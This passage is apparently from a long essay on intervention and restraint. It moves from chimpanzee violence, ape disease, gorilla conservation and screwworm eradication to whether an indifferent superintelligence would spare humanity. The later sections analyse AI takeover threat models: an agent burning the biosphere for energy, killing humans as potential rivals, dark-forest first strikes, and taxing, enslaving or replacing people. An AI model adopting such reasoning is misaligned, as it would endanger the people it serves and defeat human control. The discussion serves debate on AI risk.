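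Wilson and most of the other researchers replied in Horgan's *Chimp-Violence Researchers Respond to Criticism on Cross-Check* that feeding is neither necessary nor sufficient for killing. There was evidence of killing at seven of the eight chimpanzee sites where nobody had provided food. This is a good answer to Power, who thought feeding had created the behaviour, but it is less conclusive against the milder claim that bananas made the fighting at Gombe worse. Few communities in the sample had ever received food, and the averaged estimate of feeding's effect is close to zero partly because most of the well-supported models leave feeding out.

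Later events at Ngogo support Wilson's side. *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how that community also split in two. The University of Arizona's *Wild chimpanzees demonstrate rare instance of division and collective violence* reports that the separation was complete by 2018 and over the next six years the western group attacked seven adult males and 17 infants of the central group. So chimpanzees can split and attack their former companions without being fed bananas. *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* (Wood, Watts and colleagues, 2025) found that after an earlier series of killings enlarged Ngogo's territory, females had more young and more infants survived. Killing neighbours seems to have helped the group reproduce, as the evolutionary explanation predicts.

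But Ngogo wasn't free of human influence. Live Science's *Chimpanzees in Uganda are locked in a deadly 'civil war'* lists events that may have weakened ties within the group, including six adult deaths in 2014, a change of alpha male in 2015, and a respiratory epidemic that killed 25 chimpanzees in 2017. *Simultaneous outbreaks of respiratory disease in wild chimpanzees* (2019) traced that epidemic, and another nearby, to viruses of human origin. The epidemic can't be the whole explanation, because the group had troubles before it. Still, although the researchers never fed the chimpanzees, they can't be sure that neither they nor other people in the forest affected the group's politics.

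### Infections from people

The evidence that human viruses kill apes is much stronger than the evidence that bananas make them violent. In May 1999, all 32 members of a chimpanzee community in the Taï forest of Côte d'Ivoire fell ill, and six died. *An ounce of prevention is better* reports that Taï's other two study communities had six more outbreaks by 2009, four of them fatal. Tests on the carcasses found common human respiratory viruses, which had weakened the animals before a second, bacterial infection killed them.

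*Common cold viruses circulating in children threaten wild chimpanzees* reports that outbreaks at Gombe in 1968, 1975, 1978 and 1987 killed between 8 and 17 per cent of the chimpanzees. Nobody identified a human virus in these outbreaks, so some may have had other causes. The paper also warns that adults can carry children's cold viruses to chimpanzees without symptoms. A rule that sends coughing researchers home would not keep these carriers away.

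The risk comes largely from habituation, which means getting animals used to people through repeated neutral encounters. Wild apes normally keep their distance, which protects them from infection, and habituation removes this protection. Yet *Outbreaks of human respiratory syncytial virus in wild gorillas* (2026) calls habituation essential to conservation, because it makes research possible and brings in jobs and money from tourism.

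Staying out of the forest can leave apes unprotected from disease. *Consequences of Non-Intervention for Infectious Disease in African Great Apes* (2011) reports that one strain of Ebola had killed about a third of the world's gorillas in two decades. Ebola passes to apes from other forest animals, so it can reach groups that no researcher has visited. A vaccine might protect them, but someone would have to get close enough to deliver it.

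### Daily guards and vets for gorillas

The mountain gorillas of the Virunga volcanoes, on the borders of Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, have had more help than almost any other wild animals. Poaching and habitat loss had reduced them to about 250 by 1981. Rangers then began to patrol the whole area more heavily, and eventually removed over 1,500 snares a year. Groups habituated to people have received much more help. A team of field staff now guards each of these groups throughout the day, and vets treat gorillas with life-threatening injuries or illnesses.

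In *Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas*, Robbins, Gray and colleagues (2011) compared habituated and unhabituated gorilla groups from 1967 to 2008. After adjusting for gorillas that moved between the two kinds of group, they found that the habituated population grew by 4.1 per cent a year while the unhabituated one shrank by 0.7 per cent. At those rates, the habituated population would double in about 17 years, and the unhabituated one would lose a quarter of its members in 40 years.

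Robbins and colleagues counted 112 treatments to find out how much the vets contributed: 42 for snare wounds, 42 for respiratory disease and 28 for other problems. If all the treated gorillas had died without treatment, the habituated population would have grown by only 2.2 per cent a year. Medicine therefore accounts for at most 1.9 of the 4.8 percentage points between the two populations' growth rates, or about 40 per cent. Some of the gorillas would presumably have recovered anyway, so the true share is probably lower. Robbins and colleagues attribute the rest mainly to the guards, who keep poachers away.

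That conclusion rests largely on ruling out alternatives. Simulations suggested that luck alone could explain only a small part of the gap. Among the habituated groups, neither scarce food nor large group size seemed to reduce the number of surviving young. But the data on unhabituated gorillas came only from occasional censuses, with no records of individual births and deaths, and the groups to be habituated weren't chosen at random. *Ecological drivers of helminth infection patterns* suggests that differences in vegetation across the volcanoes may also have affected growth. Daily protection probably explains most of the gap, since snares and shootings were known causes of death, but the exact contribution of each factor is uncertain.

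Some of the treatment may also have been for illnesses that the programme caused. Respiratory outbreaks made more than 245 habituated gorillas ill and killed 16. Nobody established how many of these infections came from people, but tourists and staff were an obvious possible source. The habituated gorillas still did far better overall, so the extra risk of disease was apparently worth taking.

The population kept growing, to around 650 by 2016, but it lives in forest surrounded by farms and has little room to spread. *Validating faecal glucocorticoid metabolite analysis in the Virunga mountain gorilla* reports that encounters between groups became up to six times more frequent in some areas. These encounters can badly injure males and sometimes kill infants. Saving more gorillas therefore created a problem that the smaller population didn't have, though this doesn't mean the rescue was a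 mistake.

### Removing a parasite

The New World screwworm is a fly that lays its eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals. The maggots eat living flesh, and an untreated animal may die. From the middle of the twentieth century, the United States fought the fly by rearing huge numbers of screwworms, sterilising them with radiation and dropping them from planes. A female mates only once, so if her mate is sterile she leaves no offspring.

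A simple model shows why the method can work so well, and why it needs so many flies. Suppose there are *N* wild females and as many wild males, *S* sterile males that compete equally well for mates, and a population that would multiply by *R* each generation if left alone. A female's chance of finding a fertile mate is *N*/(*N* + *S*), so the number of females in the next generation is

*R* × *N* × *N*/(*N* + *S*)

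The population shrinks only if *S* is greater than (*R* − 1) × *N*. The table uses invented numbers, with a million wild females at the start and *R* equal to 5, so the threshold at the start is 4 million sterile males.

| Generation | Wild females, with 9 million sterile males released each time | Wild females, with 3 million |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 500,000 | 1,250,000 |
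| 2 | about 132,000 | about 1,840,000 |
| 3 | about 9,500 | about 3,490,000 |
| 4 | about 50 | about 9,390,000 |

If enough sterile flies are released each time, each release works better than the last because fewer wild males are left to compete with the sterile ones. If there are too few, the wild population keeps growing despite the releases, and each release works less well.

Officials date eradication in the United States to 1966, but KSL's *A billion flies are now in the screwworm fight* notes that the country confirmed 473 cases in 1971 and nearly 100,000 the next year. The campaign eventually pushed the fly out of Mexico and Central America too, and a programme in Panama kept releasing sterile flies to stop it from returning north. The entomologist Edward Burgess told ETV Bharat's *What To Know About The New World Screwworm Fly* (2026) that similar programmes outside Panama had largely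 shut down. Eradication had removed the problem that made people willing to pay for them.

A New World screwworm outbreak began in Panama in 2023. It spread through Costa Rica and Nicaragua to Mexico, where officials detected it in late 2024, and reached Texas in June 2026 (CBS News, *What to know about the flesh-eating New World screwworm fly*). By then it had infested more than 171,700 animals and 2,000 people outside the United States. At the end of the summer, the US agriculture secretary cited August's count of only four cases as a sign of success. But KEDT's *Screwworm cases surpass 190 in U.S. as November infestations surge* (2026) reports 36 cases in October and 104 in November up to the 29th, bringing the total since June to 191. The government had already released more than a billion sterile flies, but *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (Davies, 2026) reports that a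 shortage of them was holding back the response.

Making the screwworm extinct would remove the need for a permanent barrier. Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues ask whether that could be right in *Deliberate extinction by genome modification* (*Science*, 2025). Scientists have already modified a strain of screwworm so that its females die unless they receive an antibiotic. Releasing fertile males of this strain would pass the trait to wild flies for a few generations. A gene drive, which makes nearly all offspring inherit a trait, could spread the trait much further, though nobody has yet developed and approved one for this purpose.

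The case for making the screwworm extinct is that the fly causes severe suffering in livestock, wild animals and some people. But the species may have value in itself, and it may be useful, for example by limiting the number of deer. Researchers know of no serious ecological damage from its earlier eradication in North and Central America, but they haven't studied its ecological role closely. Most of the ethicists, ecologists, conservation biologists and others who wrote the article find the case for extinction compelling. In the article, "full extinction" means that no flies remain outside holding facilities, so people might be able to reverse the decision if they kept a captive stock.

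Kaebnick and colleagues are much more cautious about other species. Malaria kills over half a million people a year, but health workers can fight it with vaccines, bed nets and treatment without wiping out the mosquitoes that carry the parasite. None of the group would use a gene drive to clear rats from an island if it carried more than a negligible risk of wiping out the species worldwide. They would normally let local people decide about releases of modified organisms, with a primary role for Indigenous peoples. Full extinction is harder to leave to local people alone, since people elsewhere also have a stake in it. Only people take part in either kind of decision, though screwworms and their hosts are also affected.

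### Whether to reduce suffering in the wild

Most of these interventions protected farm animals, endangered species or people. Some philosophers think the suffering of ordinary wild animals is itself a reason to intervene, whether or not humans caused it.

The philosopher Oscar Horta argues in *Debunking the Idyllic View of Natural Processes* (2010) that there is probably more suffering than happiness in nature. Many animals have huge numbers of young, and in a stable population only about two per female survive to breed. A screwworm can lay 3,000 eggs, so about 2,998 of her offspring must die early. If the young of such species can suffer, a great many of them suffer as they starve or are eaten early in life. Horta thinks we should help wild animals when we can do so without causing more harm, as we would help people in the same situation.

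Nobody knows whether a newly hatched fish or insect can suffer, so total suffering is very uncertain. A more troubling objection is that if most wild lives are worse than no life at all, paving over a forest might count as an improvement. Tsiolkovsky drew a similar conclusion when he proposed destroying primitive animal life to end its agony. Horta can reply that killing isn't the only way to reduce suffering, and that vaccines, rescues and research are better first steps. This is a good reason not to start by destroying habitats, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because an agent that could replace an ecosystem painlessly would still need some other reason to keep it.

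In *The Meat Eaters* (2010), Jeff McMahan argues that if we could let carnivorous species die out gradually, or replace them with plant-eaters, without doing more harm than good, we would have a reason to do it. He accepts that without predators, their prey might multiply, strip the vegetation and starve, and he does not think we should try it with our present knowledge. His argument has little practical force for humans today, but it would matter a great deal to an agent that could predict the effects correctly.

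One could also object that tigers are valuable as a species. McMahan replies that we have to weigh this value against the suffering of the animals they eat, and that species have always appeared and died out. People who think a living species is irreplaceable won't find this very persuasive, but they still have to explain why prey should suffer so that the species can survive.

Martha Nussbaum makes a more qualified case in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) and *Justice for Animals* (2023). She thinks each animal should be able to live a life characteristic of its kind, with health, movement and company. She rejects the idea that nature knows best, and argues that people already affect every habitat, so they can't claim to be leaving animals alone. She therefore favours medical help and protection from human harm, but is wary of any general attempt to stop predation, because such an attempt could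 go badly wrong.

Predators pose a difficulty for this view, because a tiger's characteristic life includes killing gazelles. Nussbaum replies that what matters is the tiger's ability to use its predatory skills, which may not require killing. Her example is a zoo that gave a tiger a heavy ball on a rope. This may work for a captive tiger whose keepers bring it meat, but a wild tiger has to hunt to eat. Her theory supports removing snares from the forest, but it is less clear about what to do about the tigers there.

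In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue that people should generally leave wild animals alone, as sovereign communities with a right to their territory and to run their own lives. In their view, wild animals are competent enough for sovereignty because they find food, avoid danger and raise young without human management. Donaldson and Kymlicka would still allow help that leaves this independence intact, such as rescuing an injured animal or stopping a disaster.

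Horta objects that if almost all the children in a human community died, it would count as a failed state and outsiders would be expected to step in. Walzer's own exceptions for massacre and enslavement rest on a similar idea. Donaldson and Kymlicka reply that danger is part of the life these animals are adapted to, and that removing it would mean controlling their food, movement and breeding forever, which would turn the forest into a zoo. This reply works well for gorillas and wolves, which would lose a life they can manage, but less well for animals that die within hours of hatching and never have any independence to lose.

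### Which reasons for restraint apply to ecosystems

Ignorance is as good a reason for caution with ecosystems as with human societies, and perhaps a better one. After decades of observation, primatologists still disagree about what caused a few dozen chimpanzee deaths. Ecosystems contain thousands of species, and most have been studied far less than chimpanzees. As with the plague, this ignorance is a reason to start with a small trial.

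Knock-on effects remain a problem even when an agent can forecast them accurately. An agent might know that healthier gorillas will fight more often, and still have to decide whether to manage the fights. Many interventions also need constant upkeep. The gorillas' guards depend on donations and tourism, and the barrier against the screwworm depends on factories that breed flies. Before starting, an agent should ask whether anyone will keep the work going once the original danger is no longer visible.

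Self-determination is harder to apply to animals, because they have no political will to override. Mill's argument about winning one's own freedom doesn't apply to them, and the institutions Walzer wanted to protect have at most a distant counterpart in the habits chimpanzees learn from each other.

Individual animals do have preferences, though, and show some of them clearly. A gorilla that runs from people is refusing their company, and habituation overcomes this refusal over months or years. The treatment that follows may be good for the gorilla, but its refusal is still a reason to habituate no more groups than necessary, which Robbins and colleagues also recommend because of the risk of disease.

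## Would an agent that cares little about weaker beings spare them?

The rangers who guard the Virunga gorillas want them to survive. An agent without that wish may harm weaker beings because it wants the same resources, because it sees them as possible future rivals, or as a side effect of something else. It may do so even though space is large and a very capable agent could presumably get what it needs elsewhere, which is why some people expect it to leave weaker beings alone.

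### Reasons to harm without hostility

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI researcher Nate Soares argues that a superintelligence indifferent to people doesn't have to choose between Earth and the uninhabited asteroids. It can mine the asteroids and also burn the living world for fuel, as long as the fuel yields more energy than it takes to collect.

Living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning them all would release roughly 2 × 10²² joules, which the Sun emits in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. That energy would add almost nothing for an agent that had already surrounded the Sun with collectors, but it might matter to one that was just starting out. In *Transcript*, a question-and-answer session with the podcast Bankless, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky says that consuming the energy on Earth's surface would let such an agent start colonising the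 universe slightly earlier. The resource motive is therefore strongest at the beginning, when the agent has few other sources of energy.

An agent can kill weaker beings through side effects, even if it takes nothing from them. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) examines how a civilisation's energy use warms its planet, since nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. A planet's temperature, measured from absolute zero, rises with the fourth root of the power it must radiate. Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. If an agent ran fusion reactors on the surface that released a tenth of that much heat, the average temperature would rise by about 6 °C, before counting the effects of melted ice or extra water vapour. If the reactors released as much heat as Earth absorbs from sunlight, it would rise by about 48 °C.

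Soares also argues that a superintelligence would have reason to fear humans, because people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real threat to the first. He thinks destroying humanity would be easier than monitoring everyone closely enough to prevent this. But killing people is only one way to stop them from building a rival. Chip factories and data centres are much easier to find than eight billion people, so an agent with even a slight reason to keep people alive could destroy those instead, while an indifferent agent would do whichever took less effort.

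In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects people to fight back against an AI takeover, so that either relatively few of them die or all of them do. He doubts that explosive industrial growth would kill people incidentally, because that would require them to lose nearly all their power almost at once. If he is right, the danger comes more from the struggle for control than from the pollution afterwards.

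### The "dark forest" argument for striking first

In Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008), fear of future rivals governs relations between civilisations. The argument assumes that every civilisation wants above all to survive, and that civilisations keep growing while the amount of matter stays the same. Civilisations many light years apart can't check each other's intentions, and each knows that the other can't either. A less advanced civilisation might also make a sudden leap in technology and overtake a stronger one before the stronger one hears of it. So the universe is like a dark forest full of silent hunters, and anyone who finds another civilisation should destroy it while it is weak.

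Suppose *p* is the chance that a weaker civilisation will one day destroy the agent if left alone, and *q* is the chance that attacking it will lead to the agent's destruction, either by survivors or by somebody else who notices. An agent that cares only about surviving, and has no other options, should attack if *p* is greater than *q*. The novel gives good reasons to think that *p* is greater than zero, but it needs to show that *p* is greater than *q*. To make *q* small, the agent would have to kill everyone at once, including any settlers it hadn't found.

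The argument also depends heavily on distance. A civilisation a hundred light years away sees its neighbour as it was a century ago, and may have to act on that old information. The observer above the port can see the present, so it would notice the first factory long before the first rocket and could intervene at any point in between. It therefore has little reason to kill people who still use sailing ships because of what their descendants might build.

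Earth's atmosphere has also contained oxygen, which a distant astronomer could detect, for more than two billion years. Earth's survival is weak evidence, since there may be no hunters within range. But a hunter worried about sudden leaps in technology would have had good reason to strike long before anyone built a radio.

### What it would cost to spare Earth's sunlight

An agent that wanted as much energy as possible might surround the Sun with collectors, forming a Dyson sphere. Yudkowsky calculates how much energy such an agent would give up by sparing Earth in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024).

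Earth has radius *R* and orbits at distance *d* from the Sun. It intercepts light over a disc of area π*R*², while the whole sphere at that distance has area 4π*d*². The share of sunlight that reaches Earth is therefore

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = *R*² / 4*d*² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

A gap of that size would have to follow Earth around its orbit. If the agent preferred a fixed gap, it could leave open a ring 2*R* wide and 2π*d* long, which takes up

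4π*Rd* / 4π*d*² = *R* / *d* ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁵

of the sphere. That is nearly 100,000 times as much, though still a small fraction.

Both figures assume collectors close to Earth's distance from the Sun. The Sun is about 109 times as wide as Earth, so collectors closer to the Sun must leave a wider gap to keep the whole Sun visible from Earth. At Mercury's average distance, a moving gap would take up about 0.0014 per cent of the sphere and a fixed ring about 0.7 per cent. The agent could still use collectors further out to catch most of the light that passed through the opening and missed Earth.

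| What the agent leaves uncollected | Share of the Sun's output | Equivalent amount of full output per year |
|---|---|---|
| Only the light that reaches Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.014 seconds |
| A moving gap at Mercury's distance | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 7 minutes |
| A fixed ring at Earth's distance | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 22 minutes |
| A fixed ring at Mercury's distance | 0.7 per cent | 2.7 days |

Keeping only people alive could take much less energy. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output.

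These figures matter only if some agent wants nearly all the sunlight. Yudkowsky compares such an agent to the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn even when it could win without one, because a general search for winning positions produces that behavior. Some agents might be content with less, but he expects companies to keep building more ambitious ones, and one of those would be enough to enclose the Sun.

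### Whether Earth would freeze without the gap

Soares writes that the biosphere would freeze if an AI enclosed the Sun. This is doubtful because, as Wright (2023) explains in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, a Dyson sphere has to radiate away all the energy it receives, except any it sends out in another form, such as a radio beam. Even energy used for computation leaves as heat.

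If the collectors were well inside Earth's orbit and gave off heat evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about as much power as it does now, but as infrared. A simple estimate, which assumes that Earth absorbed all the infrared and had no greenhouse effect, puts its average temperature at about 5 °C, compared with about 15 °C today. But plants can't photosynthesise with infrared, so most life would starve in the dark rather than freeze. Yudkowsky's version of the argument avoids the mistake, because he asks only whether the agent would spare some sunlight "not transformed to infrared".

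Earth would freeze if the agent sent enough of the Sun's energy elsewhere. If it beamed a third of the Sun's output out of the solar system, Earth's temperature would be about −22 °C by the same estimate.

If the agent left a gap in the collectors to let sunlight reach Earth, the planet would receive its normal sunlight plus the collectors' waste heat. This would roughly double the power Earth receives and raise its average temperature above 45 °C. To keep Earth habitable, the agent would also have to direct the waste heat away from the planet or shield the planet from it.

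Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, calculates that a sphere of solar panels beyond Earth's orbit would still warm the planet, even though it would block none of Earth's sunlight. A complete sphere would warm it by 140 °C, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. Peters also describes a partial version at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun. According to pv magazine, it would cover 22 per cent of the sphere, collect 4 per cent of the Sun's energy and warm Earth by less than 3 °C.

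| Collectors | Sunlight on Earth | Average temperature |
|---|---|---|
| None | Normal | About 15 °C |
| Complete, inside Earth's orbit | None | About 5 °C |
| The same, with a third of the energy beamed away | None | About −22 °C |
| The same, with a gap for Earth and no energy beamed away | Normal | Above 45 °C |
| Complete, outside Earth's orbit | Normal | 140 °C warmer than now |
| Partial, at 2.13 times Earth's distance | Normal | Less than 3 °C warmer than now |

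The partial version is the only one of these arrangements that leaves Earth comfortable without further effort, and it gives up 96 per cent of the Sun's energy. An agent that wanted nearly all of the Sun's energy could not spare Earth simply by ignoring it. It would have to plan around Earth and keep doing so as its collectors drifted and wore out, though it would probably still give up only a tiny share of the energy.

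### Would an agent pay a tiny cost?

Yudkowsky compares the light Earth needs to $77 of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily give you $77, but he would have to want to. Similarly, the Sun's size doesn't protect Earth unless the agent has some reason to leave Earth's light alone. The comparison is a good reply to anyone who relies on the size of the solar system alone, but it doesn't show whether an agent would have such a reason. Yudkowsky agrees in the Bankless session that a very small amount of care would be enough.

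The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an agent is fairly likely to care that much. Humans care a little about what weaker creatures want, even when those creatures have no power over them, and he believes we would collectively devote well over a millionth of our resources to giving them what they want. Humans are the only highly intelligent species we have observed, so he finds it odd to be confident that other minds would care a million times less. An agent with many preferences would also have many chances to end up with a kind one, and acting on it would take too few resources to hinder the agent much. Christiano still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50 per cent.

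Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to particular features of our history, such as the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to understand other people. He thinks an AI trained by current methods would be very unlikely to share it. Christiano answers that if so many separate influences made humans kinder, other minds have probably had their own influences towards kindness. AI systems, for example, learn from human writing, and their makers reward them for appearing kind. He accepts, though, that evolution shaped our kindness while we were fairly dim, whereas an AI's training continues after it becomes clever. He also accepts that enough training on tasks where kindness is a handicap would eventually remove it.

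The size of the cost shows how little concern would be needed. Let *w* be the value the agent places on Earth's survival, as a fraction of the value it gets from the Sun's whole output. If it values energy in proportion to the amount, it should leave the gap whenever

*w* > 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

An agent with *w* at one millionth would gain more than 2,000 times as much from sparing Earth as it lost.

But this assumes that sparing Earth is the best way to satisfy the agent's concern. The LessWrong discussion *I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring"* questions whether caring slightly about people implies spending a small share of one's resources on them. An agent that likes there to be happy people could use Earth's material to run a much larger number of happy simulated people, and the existing people would be in the way. One commenter in the discussion replies that humans often don't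 reason like this. Even fairly utilitarian people, who want to produce as much good as possible, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy.

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, develops the worry with three imagined agents, meant as illustrations rather than predictions. One grants every wish until somebody wishes for the end of humanity, another enforces the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, and a third counts nearly all animals equally and builds a paradise for nematode worms. Yudkowsky and Soares argue more generally that an agent's preferences affect one another, so an agent that liked humans would probably also want to change them, just as conservationists might remove painful parasites from nature if they could.

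Christiano replies that ordinary kindness includes noticing whether the other party objects. If humans tried to help some aliens and the aliens thought the help was as bad as murder, most people would try something else. Soares isn't convinced, and suspects that humans who met an immature alien species would teach it the meaning of friendship instead of giving it what it wanted.

Christiano's account seems right about helpers who check their plans with the people affected and accept a refusal. Such a helper doesn't need a full theory of human values to avoid the nematode paradise, because people would object to it loudly. If it couldn't work out what they wanted, it could still give them back their sunlight and leave them alone. But an agent could care about human happiness, or about the human species, without listening to objections, and it isn't obvious that training would produce the kind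 of concern that makes an agent listen.

### Whether competition would wear concern away

Even if some agents cared about people, rivals that didn't might outcompete them. Agents that put all their resources into growth would take over more territory and build more successors like themselves, until few of the kinder ones remained.

The loss of sunlight is too small to have this effect directly. Suppose a kind agent and a ruthless one both grow in proportion to the energy they use, and the kind one gives up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its energy for Earth. After the ruthless agent had doubled in size a thousand times, the kind one would be less than a millionth smaller. The kind agent could also act ruthlessly until its position was secure and be generous afterwards, if those it wanted to help were still alive.

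Competition is more dangerous early on, when the rivals are still on Earth. The land and power that people are using may then be a large share of everything an agent could get, and a rival that takes them gains a significant lead. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of an agent's resources. But slight concern might still not save most people if the agent was so impatient that it would lose much more than a millionth of what it valued by waiting a month. A race could make even a patient agent act this way.

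### How humans treat the species in their power

We can at least partly test Christiano's appeal to human conduct. *Financing Nature* (2020) estimated that the world spent between $124 billion and $143 billion a year on conserving biodiversity, which was about 0.15 per cent of world output, or 1,500 times the millionth that Christiano had in mind. The *Protected Planet Report 2024* found that protected and conserved areas covered 17.6 per cent of the world's land and inland waters and 8.4 per cent of its oceans. Some of this spending serves human interests, such as clean water and tourism, but much of it goes to species that few people will ever see.

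Humans have also driven at least 680 vertebrate species to extinction since the sixteenth century, according to an intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, which concluded in 2019 that around a million species of animals and plants were at risk. Most of the destruction was a side effect. The slender-billed curlew, a wading bird that conservationists declared extinct in 2025, suffered from hunting and from the loss of its wetlands to farming, though nobody had meant to wipe it out. *Financing Nature* also estimated that governments spent between $274 billion and $542 billion a year on farming, fishing and forestry subsidies that harm biodiversity, at least twice what the world spent on conservation.

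Whether we spare animals depends a great deal on what their land is worth to us. Lucas Joppa and Alexander Pfaff found in *High and Far* (2009) that countries tend to put protected areas on steep, high or remote land that few people want to farm. This helps Christiano's argument in one respect, because an established agent would give up far less by leaving Earth its share of the sunlight than we give up for most nature reserves. But people living on the site of a new agent's first factories would be more like animals on good farmland, which we are less likely to protect.

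An agent could save a species without saving many of its members. Humans kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, although many people who eat them would say they care about animals. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules shortly before 1920 and about 3 million by 1960, after tractors had replaced them. Soares points out that horses survived because some people like having them around. An agent that felt similarly about humans might keep a few thousand of us in a pleasant reserve.

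Humans show the slight concern for weaker beings that Christiano describes, and far more of it than his argument needs. But they override it whenever they want something else badly enough. How humans have treated weaker beings therefore gives some hope that an agent would spare us if this required almost no sacrifice, but very little hope that it would if this required a serious one. Humans are also only one species, and may not be typical.

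### Why a selfish ruler might take less than everything

An agent with no concern for people might still keep them alive because they were useful. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, builds on the economist Mancur Olson's account of autocrats. In that account, a bandit passing through a village takes everything, but one who settles there does better by taking only part of each harvest, because the villagers then have a reason to plant again. Thompson applies this reasoning to a superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight and that people can neither punish nor escape.

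In Thompson's model, it wants zinc that people produce. If it steals everything, it gets *S* at once, but people then have little reason to produce more, and it gets only *s* in each later period. If it taxes them, it gets a moderate amount, *T*, every time. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures its patience by saying how much a payoff in the next period is worth compared with the same payoff now. Taxing is at least as good as stealing when

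*T* / (1 − δ) ≥ *S* + δ*s* / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (*S* − *T*) / (*S* − *s*)

With invented payoffs of *S* = 100, *T* = 40 and *s* = 10, a superintelligence taxes if δ is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects it to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. It might even limit its own powers, for example with a fixed tax schedule, to give people the confidence to produce more. Thompson doesn't claim that life under such a ruler would be good. The same reasoning applies to enslavement, where the owner would provide food and healthcare as far as they increased output.

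The result depends on people continuing to produce something the agent wants and can't get more easily without them. Thompson defends this assumption with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. A superintelligence might make zinc more efficiently than people do but still leave that work to them, because its time would be more useful for designing spacecraft.

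Yudkowsky replies that comparative advantage assumes that both parties continue to exist. It shows that trading with people can be better than not trading, but not that it is better than taking their land and sunlight for other uses. Horses could still pull carts after the tractor arrived, but their work was often worth less than their feed.

Thompson's model changes a good deal if the agent can replace people with machines. Suppose it can take everything in the first period, spend 300 to build the machines, and receive 50 in every later period. The other payoffs stay the same.

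| Discount factor | Value of stealing | Value of taxing | Value of replacing people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | **110** | 80 | −150 |
| 0.9 | 190 | **400** | 250 |
| 0.99 | 1,090 | 4,000 | **4,750** |

An impatient agent steals, a moderately patient one taxes, and a very patient one replaces everybody with machines, because it has time to recover their cost. With these numbers, replacement is the best option when δ is above 0.96. So the patience that protects people in Thompson's model can endanger them if machines would eventually produce more than people pay in tax. Something like this happened in the Scottish Highlands in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when landlords with a long-term interest in their estates evicted tenants because sheep farming paid better than rents.

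Thompson also considers an agent with only one opportunity to steal. People could respond by producing just enough for themselves, so the agent would have to pay in advance for more. This gives them some bargaining power, but only while the agent still wants what they would make.

Finally, Thompson discusses a self-sufficient agent that has no use for human goods but harms people as a side effect. Thompson suggests that people might pay it to do less damage, as neighbours might pay a factory to pollute less. But money would be useful to the agent only if it could buy something it wanted, and it may want nothing that people sell. People would then have to hope that it valued them for some other reason, such as curiosity, or that it held back for fear of someone stronger.

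## Would an agent that wants knowledge leave its subjects undisturbed?

An agent that has no use for people's labour might still find them interesting. It can get energy and metals from many lifeless worlds, but the port's songs, laws and mathematics exist only in the port. A curious agent therefore has a reason to keep the port in existence. It has a reason not to interfere only if interfering would spoil what it wants to learn.

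### Knowledge that contact would spoil

Kuiper and Morris (1977), in *Searching for Extraterrestrial Civilizations*, considered why no extraterrestrials have contacted us. They thought fusion-powered ships could reach a tenth of the speed of light, which would let colonists spread through the galaxy in a small fraction of its age. The galaxy should therefore be either almost empty of technological civilisations or extensively colonised. If it is colonised, the colonists' silence needs an explanation.

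One explanation is that such travellers can find raw materials almost anywhere, so the most valuable thing a younger civilisation could offer them is knowledge it has worked out independently. Visitors who handed over their own science too early would end that work. If the observer published the germ theory of disease, for example, the port's physicians would stop looking for their own explanation of plague, and nobody would learn what else they might have found on the way.

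Kuiper and Morris did not think this reason for silence would last forever. *Inflation-Theory Implications for Extraterrestrial Visitation* (Deardorff, Haisch and colleagues, 2005), which argues that some UFO sightings are real visits, summarises when it would end. Contact would cut our development short if it came before we knew enough to understand where the visitors could have come from and how great their head start could be. After that, we could presumably learn from them and still carry on with our own work.

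The people of the port are probably a long way from this point, but humans today may have passed it. We know of thousands of planets around other stars, and we know that many stars are billions of years older than the Sun. If we have passed it, the continuing silence needs another explanation, which may only be that the visitors are slow. *Interstellar Contact in an Evolving Universe* points out that news from the centre of the galaxy would take about 30,000 years to reach us, so 100,000 years might be the shortest meaningful interval for a galactic community. It also reports that Kuiper and Morris considered the possibility that advanced civilisations have no reason to contact us and are ignoring us, in which case their silence would come from indifference rather than restraint.

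The knowledge argument works only if the younger civilisation can discover something the older one doesn't know. The older one probably already knows any physics the younger will discover. When the port discovers germs, the observer will learn nothing new about germs, though it may learn how people like these discover them. It has more to gain from things that depend on a society's particular history, such as its languages, music and religions, or an unusual route to a familiar theorem. The Maya, for instance, developed a number system with a zero and detailed tables for the planet Venus without help from Europe. In 1562, a Spanish friar, Diego de Landa, burned many of their books, and only four are known to survive.

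### Why messages might make civilisations too alike

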